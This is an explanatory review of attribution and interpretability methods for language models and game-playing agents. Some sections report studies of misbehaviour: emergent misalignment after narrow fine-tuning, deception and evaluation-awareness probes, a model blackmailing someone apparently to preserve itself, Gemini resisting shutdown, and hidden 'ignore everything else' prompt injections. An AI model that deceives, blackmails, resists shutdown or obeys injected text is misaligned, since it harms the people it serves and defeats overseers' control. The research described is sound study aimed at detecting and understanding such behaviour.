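A persona vector is a difference in means for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts). Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The model writes responses to one prompt that elicits the trait and another that suppresses it. A second model scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers discard responses that fail either test. They then average the activations over the words of each remaining response and take the difference between the two groups' means.

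The refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything, whereas a persona vector comes from the response. If the target is the "evil" projection averaged over a response, a cruel first sentence may receive most of the credit for the cruelty of the second. Keeping the model's own words fixed, as in the French translation of "The dog is black", avoids this.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3 at different stages of its training. The vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, but they could still steer the finished chat model. The researchers also elicited "evil" by describing a character, through dialogue and through narration. Steering with the resulting vectors raised the judged evil of the model's responses by an average of 12.8,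 9.9 and 12.2 points, respectively.

Each way of eliciting the trait brought out somewhat different aspects of it. In the responses used to build the "evil" vector, harm motivated by wounded pride or an ideal was rare at every stage of training, while harm for pleasure became more common early in training. A vector built from such responses may miss a model that causes harm because it believes its cause is just.

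### Attributing a direction to training data

Persona vectors also help explain changes during training. When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, it sometimes becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reviews evidence that persona vectors predict and control such shifts. The next step is to ask which training examples caused the shifts, treating the projection onto the vector as the target and the examples as candidate causes.

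An early study of this kind, *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), found no small set of examples that was critical for learning a concept. Fine-tuning data can be more uneven. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, adapted influence functions, which estimate how a target would change if one training example had slightly more weight. The target is usually the loss on a single test answer. They replaced it with the projection $F_v$ onto a direction:

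$$I_v(z) = -\nabla_\theta F_v(x_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L(z) is the training loss on example z, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The first gradient measures how the projection changes with the model's weights, and the rest of the expression estimates how those weights would change if z counted more in the training loss.

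One test prompt was a question about how to get revenge, and the fine-tuned model recommended buying a weapon in an answer that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. When the target was the loss on this answer, the most influential training data involved topics such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. When the target was the "evil" vector, the data involved conspiracy theories, criminality and historical oppression. The loss depends on every word of the answer, including the incidental ones, while the vector represents one property of it.

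Under strong simplifications, the formula becomes a comparison of two projections:

$$v\cdot\big(a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big)$$

The first activation comes from the training answer y to a prompt x, and the second from the answer y′ that the model would have written. If the model is already polite, a polite training answer has a high projection onto a politeness vector, but the difference is close to zero because the model learns little from the example. A cruder version uses only the first projection. For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, the difference took 142 seconds and the single projection took 57 seconds.

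Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets in which half of the examples were harmful or wrong. They ranked the examples, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the models. Their full method reduced the "evil" score more reliably than ordinary influence functions. The projections, which need less compute, were competitive for bad medical advice and malicious opinions. They became unreliable for mathematical mistakes, where the single projection sometimes failed entirely, evidently because a wrong sum can worsen a model's character without looking evil itself.

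On a real set of conversations, however, the single projection did best. Training on the 5% of examples it ranked as safest gave an "evil" score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the full dataset. The score for following instructions was the same in both cases.

### Does the direction measure what its name says?

In the toy classifier, photographs of lynxes in snow have activations of (2, 2), and photographs of the same lynxes without snow have activations of (2, 1). The difference in means is (0, 1), which is h2. Calling this the snow direction would be misleading, because h2 responds just as strongly to tufts, so a lynx on bare ground scores as high as an empty snowfield. More examples would not separate snow from tufts, and the researcher would have to look at an earlier layer.

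Carelessly chosen examples add a second problem. If every snowy photograph contains a lynx and every photograph without snow shows an empty meadow, the averages are (2, 2) and (0, 0). The supposed snow direction is then (1, 1), the same as the lynx logit's, and fur receives half of the credit. Balanced examples would solve this problem but not the first one.

*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports the second problem in a language model. When about 90% of the examples for a concept came from one group of topics, an ordinary mean-based direction had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction. Its steering score fell to 0.306, from 0.565 with balanced examples. Removing the topic's direction from it raised the score to 0.583, but this required topic labels. The paper's own method reached 0.543 without them.

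Attribution can help show that a direction has the wrong name. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* examined the features behind several probes. The most informative feature for "sentiment" fired almost equally on positive and negative texts, so it probably detected the type of text. A feature that set reasoning prompts apart from simple recall responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual". One of the main features for "truthfulness" responded to place names, presumably because many false statements in the dataset were like "The capital of France is Berlin".

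The problem is more serious for test awareness, because a model that recognizes evaluations may behave differently in them. To find a direction for it, researchers usually contrast prompts that announce an evaluation with prompts that resemble ordinary use. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six versions of each and combined them with identical task texts, which gave 36 directions per model. Two directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different wordings had a cosine of 0.37. Across four sizes of the model Qwen2.5, test awareness appeared to rise with size under one choice of wording (a correlation of 0.94) and fall under another (−0.82).

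A direction that stands for a behavior may partly reflect formatting. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found no SAE feature in a small Gemma model with a cosine similarity above 0.20 to a test-awareness probe. Many of the features that differed most between the two kinds of prompt corresponded to formatting. An attribution of the probe's score could therefore trace it to the layout of multiple-choice questions.

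One can also ask the model directly. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) had Phi-3 models classify prompts as "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and applied integrated gradients to the difference between the two logits. This avoids building a direction, but it explains how a model classifies prompts when asked to, and the model might never make that distinction otherwise.

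Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes to detect deception in Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Each probe learned to tell whether the model had been instructed to play an honest or a deceptive person. The wording of these instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained 2.7%. With the standard wording, the probe scored 0.984 out of 1 at detecting lies the model was explicitly instructed to tell, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on a test of whether the model stays truthful under pressure. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised the second score to 0.697, although the researchers chose that wording after seeing the results.

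A direction from instructed lies may also differ from one for lies a model tells spontaneously. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B and found cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrications and 0.44 for omissions, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. Probes for spontaneous deception generalized better, but directions from instructed deception steered the model more strongly. An auditor looking for the causes of spontaneous lies would do better to start with examples of those lies, even though they are harder to collect.

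### Representing a property and acting on it

Even a direction with the right name may have little to do with what the model writes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* built two attribution graphs for each prompt, one ending in a probe score and the other in the logit of the next token. Removing features from Gemma-2-2B had these effects:

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
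|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the two targets lead to largely separate sets of features. The separation is weaker for truthfulness, where the features common to both graphs matter most. But the changed token is not necessarily more or less toxic or truthful, so the experiment does not show which features control those behaviors.

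In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) chose a task where the behavior is the next token. They told Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely, with "True" or "False". They ranked SAE features by their alignment with a truth probe, and separately by their effect on the "True" logit minus the "False" logit. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Removing 16 features that ranked highly in both changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random ones. The features that ranked highly only for the probe had the largest effect on the probe's score.

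Alignment doesn't measure how strongly a feature fires. When Tiwari and colleagues selected features by both alignment and firing strength, removing them changed 17.6% of the answers, up from 6.1% for the features with the best alignment. In a test on 800 statements, removing the features that ranked highly on both measures changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True", and the model's accuracy did not rise above its original 40%. The features had made the model more likely to answer "True" whether or not the statement was true, so removing them did not make it more honest.

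## Whole answers and judged behaviors as targets

A task with the answers "True" and "False" is convenient because the whole behavior fits into one token. Most answers are longer, and a language model computes no score for an answer as a whole. It computes a probability for each token, given the prompt x and everything it has already written:

$$P(\text{answer}\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\; p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots p(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1})$$

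An analyst can explain one factor of this product or the whole product, which is the probability of that exact text. The analyst can also ask a judge whether the text shows some behavior, and then explain the judge's verdict.

### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen's Attribution Contract lists five things to specify before anyone interprets the shares. Their initials spell SCOPE:

- **Score:** the number to explain, such as a logit or a log-probability.
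- **Conditioning:** what stays fixed at its actual value while other things vary.
- **Output:** the token or stretch of text that the score belongs to.
- **Process:** how the model generates text, for instance from left to right.
- **Eligible features:** the candidate causes.

For models that write from left to right, the framework describes three common settings:

| Setting | Target | Held fixed | Can receive credit |
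|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | Log-probability of one token | Nothing | Prompt and the model's earlier words |
| Next token, fixed prefix | Log-probability of one token | The model's earlier words | Prompt |
| Whole span | Log-probability of the whole text | The whole text | Prompt |

When a model translates "The dog is black", the next-token setting assigns most of the credit for "noir" to "Le chien est", and fixing the prefix moves that credit to "black". The whole-span setting explains all four words of "Le chien est noir" together. The span's log-probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, so with integrated gradients each English word's credit for the span is the sum of its credit for each of the four French words. "Dog" should therefore receive credit for "chien", even if it did little for "noir".

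Nguyen also used OLMoE's 120 answers to measure how much credit a model's own words take when they are eligible. The target was the logit of each token. Ignoring signs, the attributions were distributed as follows:

| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Formatting tokens of the chat template | 36% |
| The model's own earlier words | 29% |
| The question | 25% |
| The system prompt | 10% |

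Much of the credit for formatting went to the start-of-text token, which carries no content. When Nguyen held the model's earlier words fixed, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed. The new ranking had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the original, and the top five tokens in each had an average overlap of 0.56. Deleting the model's words from a finished heat map therefore does not give the same result as running the attribution again with those words fixed.

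This can lead to a misreading that Nguyen calls the *self-attribution fallacy*. Suppose a model invents a fact while summarizing a document. The next-token attribution gives most of the credit to the summary so far and little to the document. A developer might conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error and change how the model generates text. But the summary so far would also get much of the credit for a correct word, because it determines the grammar and the topic. To find out whether a misleading sentence in the document caused the error, the developer has to hold the summary fixed and assign credit only to the document.

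OLMoE's answers were short. In an answer of several pages, the model's own words would presumably take a larger share.

### Credit that passes through earlier words

Fixing the prefix leaves out the prompt's influence on the prefix itself. Suppose the prompt is "Ana has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2", and the model writes "12 pens" before its answer, "10". With "12" fixed, the "3" and "4" in the prompt may get almost no credit for the answer, since the model can compute it from "12" and "2".

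Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass this credit on. Their method, CAGE, runs an ordinary attribution for each generated token or sentence, with the prompt and all earlier text as candidate causes. It sets negative shares to zero and scales the rest so that they add up to 1. If "10" gets 0.8 of its credit from "12" and 0.2 from "gives away 2", and "12" gets all of its credit from "3 boxes of 4", then the boxes receive 0.8 of the credit for "10". With the shares in a matrix A, the total influence is

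$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

where A contains the direct influence, A² the influence that passes through one intermediate token, and so on.

Across several Llama and Qwen models, Walker and Ewetz report average improvements of up to 40% over methods that count only direct influence. They describe the graph as an abstraction, not as a picture of the model's internal computation. They drop the negative shares because negative values become unstable when the method multiplies them along long paths. As a result, the graph can't show that a sentence in the prompt counted against the answer.

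### Removing parts of the context

Occlusion also works for whole answers: remove part of the prompt and compute the probability of the same answer again. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses this comparison to score each prompt token:

$$A_\mu=\log\frac{p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})}{p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt without token }\mu)}$$

Removing one part at a time fails when the context is redundant. If two sentences both state the fact that the model used, removing either one may change nothing, and both get a score of zero. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, therefore remove random combinations:

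1. Generate an answer with the full context and keep it.
2. Choose a random subset of the context's sentences, remove the others, and compute the probability of the original answer.
3. Repeat this with other random subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds of the answer from which sentences were present. Its weights are the attributions.

A quarter of the random subsets lack both redundant sentences, so the fit gives each about half the credit. The fitting method also assumes that only a few sentences matter and pushes most weights to zero, which keeps the number of runs low. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer's probability, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

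To explain a single claim in a long answer, the method uses the probability of that claim given the text before it, as in the fixed-prefix setting.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish *contributive* attribution, which finds the sentences that caused a statement, from *corroborative* attribution, which finds sentences that support it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence caused the statement even though no sentence supports it. The distinction also matters for security. When attackers hid instructions in the context, such as an order to ignore everything else, ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction first in more than 95% of cases.

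### One wording and many

The log-probability of an answer measures the likelihood of one exact wording. Suppose a model can refuse a request in three wordings, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and has a 0.4 probability of complying. Adding a polite phrase to the prompt changes the refusal probabilities to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. If the target is the log-probability of the first wording, the phrase gets a share of −1.1, which suggests that it made the model much less likely to refuse, even though the total probability of a refusal is 0.6 with or without the phrase.

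One remedy is to generate a new answer after each change to the prompt and measure how similar its meaning is to that of the original answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call any function that turns text into a number in this way a "scalarizer". On summaries and answers to questions, they compared several similarity measures with the average log-probability of the original answer's tokens. Some of the similarity measures gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities, depending on the model and the task. Similarity can also be used with commercial models that return only text. But it depends on more than the behavior being explained, because two refusals that cite different reasons differ in meaning.

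The other remedy is to make the behavior itself the target. Let B be the set of all answers that count as refusals. The probability of B is the sum of the probabilities of its members, and the gradient of its logarithm is

$$\nabla\log P(B)=\sum_{y\in B}\frac{p(y)}{P(B)}\,\nabla\log p(y)=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log p(y)\,\big|\,y\in B\big]$$

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this identity for training, where B is the set of correct solutions and the gradient is taken with respect to the model's weights. The same derivation works for gradients with respect to embeddings or activations. To explain a behavior with gradients, one can therefore sample many answers, keep those that show the behavior, and average the gradients of their log-probabilities. Explaining a single refusal estimates this average from only one sample.

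### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI's research on *emergent misalignment* (general malice after fine-tuning on a narrow task) shows how researchers find the causes of a behavior that has no fixed wording. In one example from *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model listed robbing a bank first.

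Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, searched for the SAE features responsible by comparing the model before and after such training:

1. Run both models on 44 prompts that might elicit misaligned answers, and record the average activation of each feature.
2. Rank the features by how much their activation increased, and keep the top 1,000 out of 2.1 million.
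3. Add each feature to the original model's activations, or subtract it from a misaligned model's, and generate new answers.
4. Have a second model grade the answers, and keep the features that most strongly cause misalignment when added and reduce it when subtracted.

This left ten features. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o led the grader to mark 57% of the answers as misaligned. Several of the others relate to sarcasm.

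The score that these features control depends on the grader's instructions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expressed a desire for more power. A single score can also combine behaviors with different causes. When Wang and colleagues graded separate kinds of misbehavior, the toxic persona feature produced illegal recommendations in 54% of cases and factual errors in none, while a feature for satire produced illegal recommendations in 43% and factual errors in 22%.

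The feature's activation can also change before the graded behavior does. When only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. With more bad data, the score rose too. The feature would therefore be a better target than the grader's score for an early warning, though its activation alone doesn't show that the model will misbehave.

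Ranking features by how much their activation increased misses those that the training suppressed. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, looked at the 1,000 features whose activation fell most. The one with the largest drop fires at the start of the assistant's turn. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the other features that restored good behavior did little when the researchers subtracted them from the original model, so adding a feature can be enough to restore good behavior even when removing it isn't enough to cause misalignment.

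### Latent attribution

The comparison needs a version of the model without the problem, and the features that changed most don't necessarily cause the behavior. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) replace the first stage with an attribution that needs only the misbehaving model. They call an SAE feature a "latent".

They start with a prompt that the model sometimes answers badly and sometimes well, and sample one bad and one good completion. The target is the loss L of the bad completion, which is low when the model assigns that text a high probability. The candidate causes are the features at each prompt token in a middle layer. This is Nguyen's whole-span setting, with internal features in place of words.

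The exact effect of a feature would be the increase in the loss after setting the feature's projection to its average over many prompts. Measuring it would take a separate run for each of about two million features, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing estimate it from one gradient:

$$\delta_{i,t}=-(g_t\cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token t, $\bar a$ the average activation, $d_i$ the direction of feature i, and $g_t$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $a_t$. Suppose the activation's projection onto some direction is 4, the average projection is 1, and the loss falls by 0.5 for each unit of projection. Then δ is 0.5 · (4 − 1) = 1.5, so setting the projection to its average should raise the loss by about 1.5. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the whole text, this makes the completion about 4.5 times less probable.

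A high δ might only mean that the feature helps the model write English or stay on the topic, so the next step is to compute δ for the good completion of the same prompt and subtract it. If the feature's δ is 1.5 for the bad completion and 0.9 for the good one, the difference is 0.6. A feature that helps both completions equally gets zero. The final score is the average of this difference over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs of completions.

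Averaging over pairs also addresses the problem of wording. The identity for log P(B) implies that the average gradient over bad completions is the gradient of the log-probability of bad behavior, and likewise for good ones. If every completion is either good or bad, the difference between the two averages is the gradient of the log-odds of bad behavior. The method explains only why the model preferred one text to another when it uses a single pair, but it gets closer to explaining the behavior as it averages over more samples per prompt. These equalities are exact only if the loss sums over the tokens of a completion, because averaging over tokens would weight long and short answers differently.

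Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. They collected 35 pairs of completions from the first and 148 from the second. In each case, they steered with the 100 highest-scoring features, subtracting each feature from the misaligned model and adding it to a separate, well-behaved one. They then had GPT-5 grade the first model's new completions. For comparison, they did the same with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models.

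In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution could steer the behavior in either direction, and their average effect was larger. Attribution had a natural advantage because it estimates the effect on bad completions, while an activation difference doesn't involve the completions. But steering is a separate test on newly generated text, so the result is good evidence that attribution makes a better shortlist.

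The same feature ranked first in both cases. Adding it to a well-behaved model produced the largest increases of any feature tested, 53% in misalignment and 40% in undesirable validation. The feature, which Dupre la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", fires on emotionally charged political writing and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable".

The shared feature suggests that hostility toward users and excessive agreement with them, which might seem to have different causes, both depend partly on a tendency to make extreme statements. The feature could also reflect style, because subtracting the good completion removes only what the two completions share. If bad completions are usually more dramatic than good ones, a feature for drama will rank highly whatever else distinguishes them. Steering shows that the feature affects the grades, but a grader may mark an answer as misaligned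 just because its language is inflammatory.

### Attribution, gradients and the model's own completions

The formula multiplies the gradient by the activation. The gradient alone identifies features that *could* make the completion more likely, much as the refusal gradient in Gemma identified concepts that could trigger a refusal. Including the activation restricts the credit to features that *did* contribute on this prompt. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore recommend gradients for finding ways to steer a model and attribution for finding out why it behaved as it did.

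The activation factor is measured relative to the average, so a feature can also have a positive δ when its activation is unusually low. For example, the assistant feature presumably makes the bad completion less likely. If its projection on this prompt is below average, both factors are negative and δ is positive. The method can therefore detect the loss of a protective feature, which a ranking by increased activation cannot.

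For the same reason, they prefer completions that the model itself sampled. The loss can be computed for any text, including one written by a person or another model, and the attribution then explains why the model assigns that text a higher or lower probability, even if the model would never have written it. An average over such texts also would not estimate the log-odds of the behavior, because the identity requires samples from the model's own distribution.

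Like other methods that use the gradient at one point, the formula can be far off where the gradient changes between the average projection and the actual one. Integrated gradients would improve the estimate but would take more computation.

Steering also has weaknesses as a check. Researchers usually compare a feature with random directions of the same length, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing plot the typical effect of random features. *SteerCheck* (2026) warns that outperforming a random direction does not establish which concept caused the change, since a vector might disrupt the model broadly or make it oppose the user. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) uses a two-way test that helps somewhat, keeping only features that both induce misalignment in a normal model and repair a misaligned one. A purely disruptive direction is less likely to do both.

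### Behaviors that only a judge can score

Because a judge's verdict has no gradient, researchers measure how often the behavior occurs, change one candidate cause, generate new answers and measure again. The candidate cause can be a sentence in the prompt, a feature or a step in the model's reasoning. The difference between the two rates is the effect of the change.

Such estimates are noisy. With 100 answers per condition and a behavior that occurs about half the time, a difference of up to about 14 percentage points could be due to chance. Testing two million features this way is impractical, so OpenAI's researchers first made a shortlist.

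In models that reason at length before they answer, the candidate causes can be the sentences of that reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measured the effect of each sentence on the final answer by *resampling*:

1. Cut the reasoning off just before sentence S and let the model continue 100 times.
2. Keep only the continuations whose next sentence differs in meaning from S.
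3. Cut the reasoning off just after S and let the model continue another 100 times.
4. Compare the two distributions of final answers, using the KL divergence.

Without step 2, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would seem unimportant, since most continuations would restate it. The KL divergence measures any shift among the answers, but only the rates themselves show whether S made the correct answer more likely.

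They applied this to 20 solutions of difficult mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter model. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step had larger effects than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. When the target was this immediate answer, the calculations appeared to matter most. Both results make sense, because the model needs the calculated number to answer immediately, while the plan determines whether it does the calculation at all.

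In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasons that each of the five digits takes four bits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first digit's four-bit form starts with a zero. The model reaches this answer after deciding, in sentence 13, to convert the number to decimal instead. Resampling shows accuracy rising sharply at that sentence. Forcing an answer there does not reveal the rise, because the model has only decided on the conversion and has not carried it out.

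### Resampling blackmail

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling to study a judged behavior, blackmail. In a test scenario from earlier research, a model has the means to blackmail someone and sometimes does so, apparently to preserve itself. Its reasoning may include statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers resampled the reasoning of four models 100 times from each sentence, and a separate model judged whether each response was blackmail.

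Removing a sentence once often doesn't remove its idea, because the model may express it again later. Macar and colleagues kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared, and called the number of attempts the sentence's *resilience*. They then compared responses where the idea was completely absent with responses where the sentence was present. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four attempts, fewer than for any other kind of sentence. Their effect on the outcome, measured by KL divergence, was about 0.001–0.003. For a yes-or-no behavior that occurs half the time, 0.003 corresponds to a shift of three or four percentage points. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

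Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements are closer to rationalizations than to causes. The experiment supports this conclusion about the sentences themselves. It is weaker evidence about whether self-preservation was a motive, because the prompt stayed the same throughout and could have influenced the plan without the model mentioning its survival.

Another of their experiments shows that this can happen. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer and selected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then moved the first few sentences of that reasoning to a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had shifted many small steps in the reasoning, so a search for one decisive sentence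 would have missed its effect.

The effect of editing a model's reasoning also depends on where the new sentences come from. Macar and colleagues tried to prevent blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns into the reasoning. Sentences written by hand or taken from other reasoning had effects close to zero on the final decision. The researchers also sampled sentences from the model itself at the same point until one had the intended meaning. These had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A handwritten edit may therefore have no effect simply because the sentence doesn't fit the surrounding reasoning.

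Testing whether a model's apparent motive comes from the prompt requires changing the prompt. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sometimes resisted being shut down in the middle of a task. The model's reasoning suggested that it was trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. This makes a misunderstanding more likely than a self-preservation drive strong enough to override instructions, although a clear order could also suppress a weaker drive.

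## Value function and policy as targets in a game-playing agent

An agent's apparent goal is easier to test in a game than in a conversation, because a researcher can move the object the agent seems to be pursuing and watch where the agent goes. Researchers did this with the video game CoinRun after an attribution study suggested that an agent trained on the game valued its coin.

### The game and the network

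*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a game in which the agent's character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between. Touching an obstacle kills the character, and collecting the coin earns the only reward. The game generates levels at random, so memorizing one route doesn't help with the next level.

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network to play CoinRun from one small image at a time, with no memory. Its last layer has ten outputs. Nine are logits for the possible actions. Softmax turns these into the policy, the probabilities from which the agent samples its next move. The tenth output is the value function, an estimate of the reward to come. Since the coin is the only reward, the value is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level, reduced by 0.1% for every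 time step it still needs. An agent that is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps should have a value of 0.999^100, or about 90%.

In networks of this type, called actor-critic models, the policy is the actor and the value function is the critic. During training, an action becomes more probable if it turns out better than the critic predicted. After training, the agent plays from the policy alone, so deleting the value output would not change its moves.

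### Attributing the value function

Hilton and colleagues chose the value function as their main target. They used integrated gradients, with a baseline of all-zero activations, to attribute its output to the activations of a middle layer with 32 channels. Each attribution therefore belonged to one channel at one position in the image.

The researchers then grouped the channels into a few features. They collected attributions from a few thousand frames and applied non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of non-negative numbers by combining a few patterns. Attributions can be negative, so they listed the positive and negative parts separately. Most patterns consisted largely of one channel, and the frames that activated it most strongly showed what it detected, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left. Because the researchers grouped attributions instead of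 activations, the features reflect what affects the value and not just what activates a channel.

In the resulting maps, coins usually raised the value and enemies lowered it. The maps also explained some errors. In one frame, the value rose from 95% to 98% because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behavior.

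To test the features, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that the next layer no longer received a chosen feature. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures:

| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
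| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature had about 39% of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must also detect them in other ways. But the edit did change how the agent played, so a feature found by explaining the value function can evidently affect the policy too. This makes sense because both outputs use the same hidden layers. However, Hilton and colleagues made these edits only for hazards, not for the coin.

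### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained their own agents on the normal game and tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Goal misgeneralization* means that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained on. The team also tested the model that Hilton and colleagues had published, which ignored the coin too.

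Such agents still collect many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that cycled randomly through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, their agents missed far fewer coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

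The team that moved the coin also applied Hilton and colleagues' attribution tools to the altered levels. The coin generally no longer received positive credit. Several features responded to coins, but also to buzzsaws or colored ground. In one run through a level, the value estimate rose most when the agent was about to reach the wall at the far right.

Hilton agreed that the agent was trying to reach the end of the level, but raised two problems with the new attributions. The published model was trained on the original version of the game, which shows the agent's speed as gray squares in a corner of the image. The altered levels came from a later version without these squares, so more than the coin's position had changed. The team had also derived its features from the altered levels, so the old coin feature might still have contributed to the value, but too weakly for the grouping to pick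 it out. If its contribution had fallen, the feature might have responded less to a misplaced coin, or the later layers might have used it less.

A simpler test by Langosco and colleagues avoids both problems. They compared their own agent's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This is good evidence about their agent, but Hilton and colleagues' model may have been different, since its value estimate had jumped at a shape that only resembled a coin.

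### Predicting reward and choosing actions

The value function and the policy can favor different places. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The value estimate peaked just in front of the wall, so an agent that followed it would have stopped there or come back. But the agent went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Training had rewarded the coin, but the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, and the actor had learned to move right. Even a perfectly accurate attribution of the value function would have misled readers about where this agent was going.

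A feature can contribute to the value of an action without affecting which action the agent chooses, even when the value function is correct. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) give the example of a grid with two rows of two squares, where the best move is always north. Moving north is worth 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper row. The prediction is 8.5 if the agent's position is unknown, and falls to 8 on learning that the agent is in the lower row. The row therefore contributes −0.5 to the value of moving north, although the agent would move north from either row.

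In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws. The value is therefore 0 in every position, and every square gets a share of 0, including the two squares whose marks force the agent to block.

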